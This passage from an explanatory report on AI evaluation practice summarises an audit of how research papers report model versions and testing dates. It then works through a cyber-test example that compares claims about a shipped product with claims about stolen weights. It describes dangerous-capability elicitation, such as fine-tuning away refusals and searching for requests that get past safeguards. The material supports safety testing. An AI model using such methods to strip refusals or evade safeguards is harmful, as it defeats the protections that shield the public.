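The share of papers that reported every applicable detail rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than about the models tested. A reader could easily mistake a result for one model without tools for a limit of the whole technology.

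The audit also compared each paper's best model with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers didn't give a testing date, so the audit usually assumed one 180 days before publication. Among 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful in general, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the typical gap.

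A paper's conclusion can be correct even if the paper tested old models. The audit found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones, and it did not rerun any experiments. It gives strong evidence that papers leave out details, but only weak evidence of how often those details would have changed the result.

### A competency model for a cyber test

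Suppose a developer has 200 exercises in a closed practice network, 20 of them much harder than the rest. The competency model has three variables: finding weaknesses in software, exploiting them, and carrying out a plan over many steps. The same exercises can support claims about the shipped product and about stolen weights, but the tests for these two claims differ in almost everything else.

| | Shipped product | Weights held by a well-resourced attacker |
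|---|---|---|
| Claim | In ordinary use, the product completes fewer than 5% of the exercises | A skilled team with the weights can't get an agent to complete any of the 20 hardest exercises |
| Components | Model version, system prompt, scaffold, tools, usage limits and safeguards | The weights, plus any fine-tuned copies, scaffolds and tools the team could build |
| Fixed | All the components | The attacker's assumed money, time and skill |
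| Averaged over | Wording of requests and repeated runs | Nothing, since one reliable method is enough |
| Maximised over | Nothing | Fine-tuning, prompts, scaffolds, inference budget and attempts |
| Evidence needed | Realistic requests, with refusals counted as failures, and new tests after updates | A version that doesn't refuse, full access to the weights, and scores at several levels of effort and budget |
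| Disclosure | Exact version, date, settings, wording of requests, refusals and number of runs | Assumed attacker, hours and money spent, methods tried, budgets, discarded runs and safety margin |

Refusals count as failures of the product, but an attacker could train them away, so the evaluators should remove them before testing the weights.

Suppose the product completes 2 of the 200 exercises, or 1%. If the results are independent, the true rate is probably below about 4%, so the claim about ordinary use holds. After a month of elicitation, the version that doesn't refuse completes 90 exercises, including 3 of the hardest. If the evaluators confirm even one of those 3, the claim about the weights is false. The developer could reasonably offer the product to ordinary customers but would have to protect the weights as a dangerous asset.

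If the agent had completed none of the hardest exercises, the developer would still need a margin. The designers could build one in by making those exercises easier than a real attack, for example by leaving out active defenders. An agent that can't complete the easier version is unlikely to carry out a real attack. The designers should have security experts check that the exercises are easier, and should set the margin before seeing any scores.

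The product test also provides little evidence about a determined customer who keeps looking for ways round the safeguards. That person uses the same product but makes many more attempts, so a claim about them needs a third test that keeps the product fixed and searches for the requests that best get past its safeguards.

For either claim, evaluators should report whether they used a raw programming interface or the consumer app, a detail that Carro and colleagues include in a system's operational context. Publishing every detail of the attacker test could help real attackers, so the developer can publish only the claim, the assumed attacker, the effort spent and the results, and give the full methods and transcripts to a regulator or an independent evaluator.
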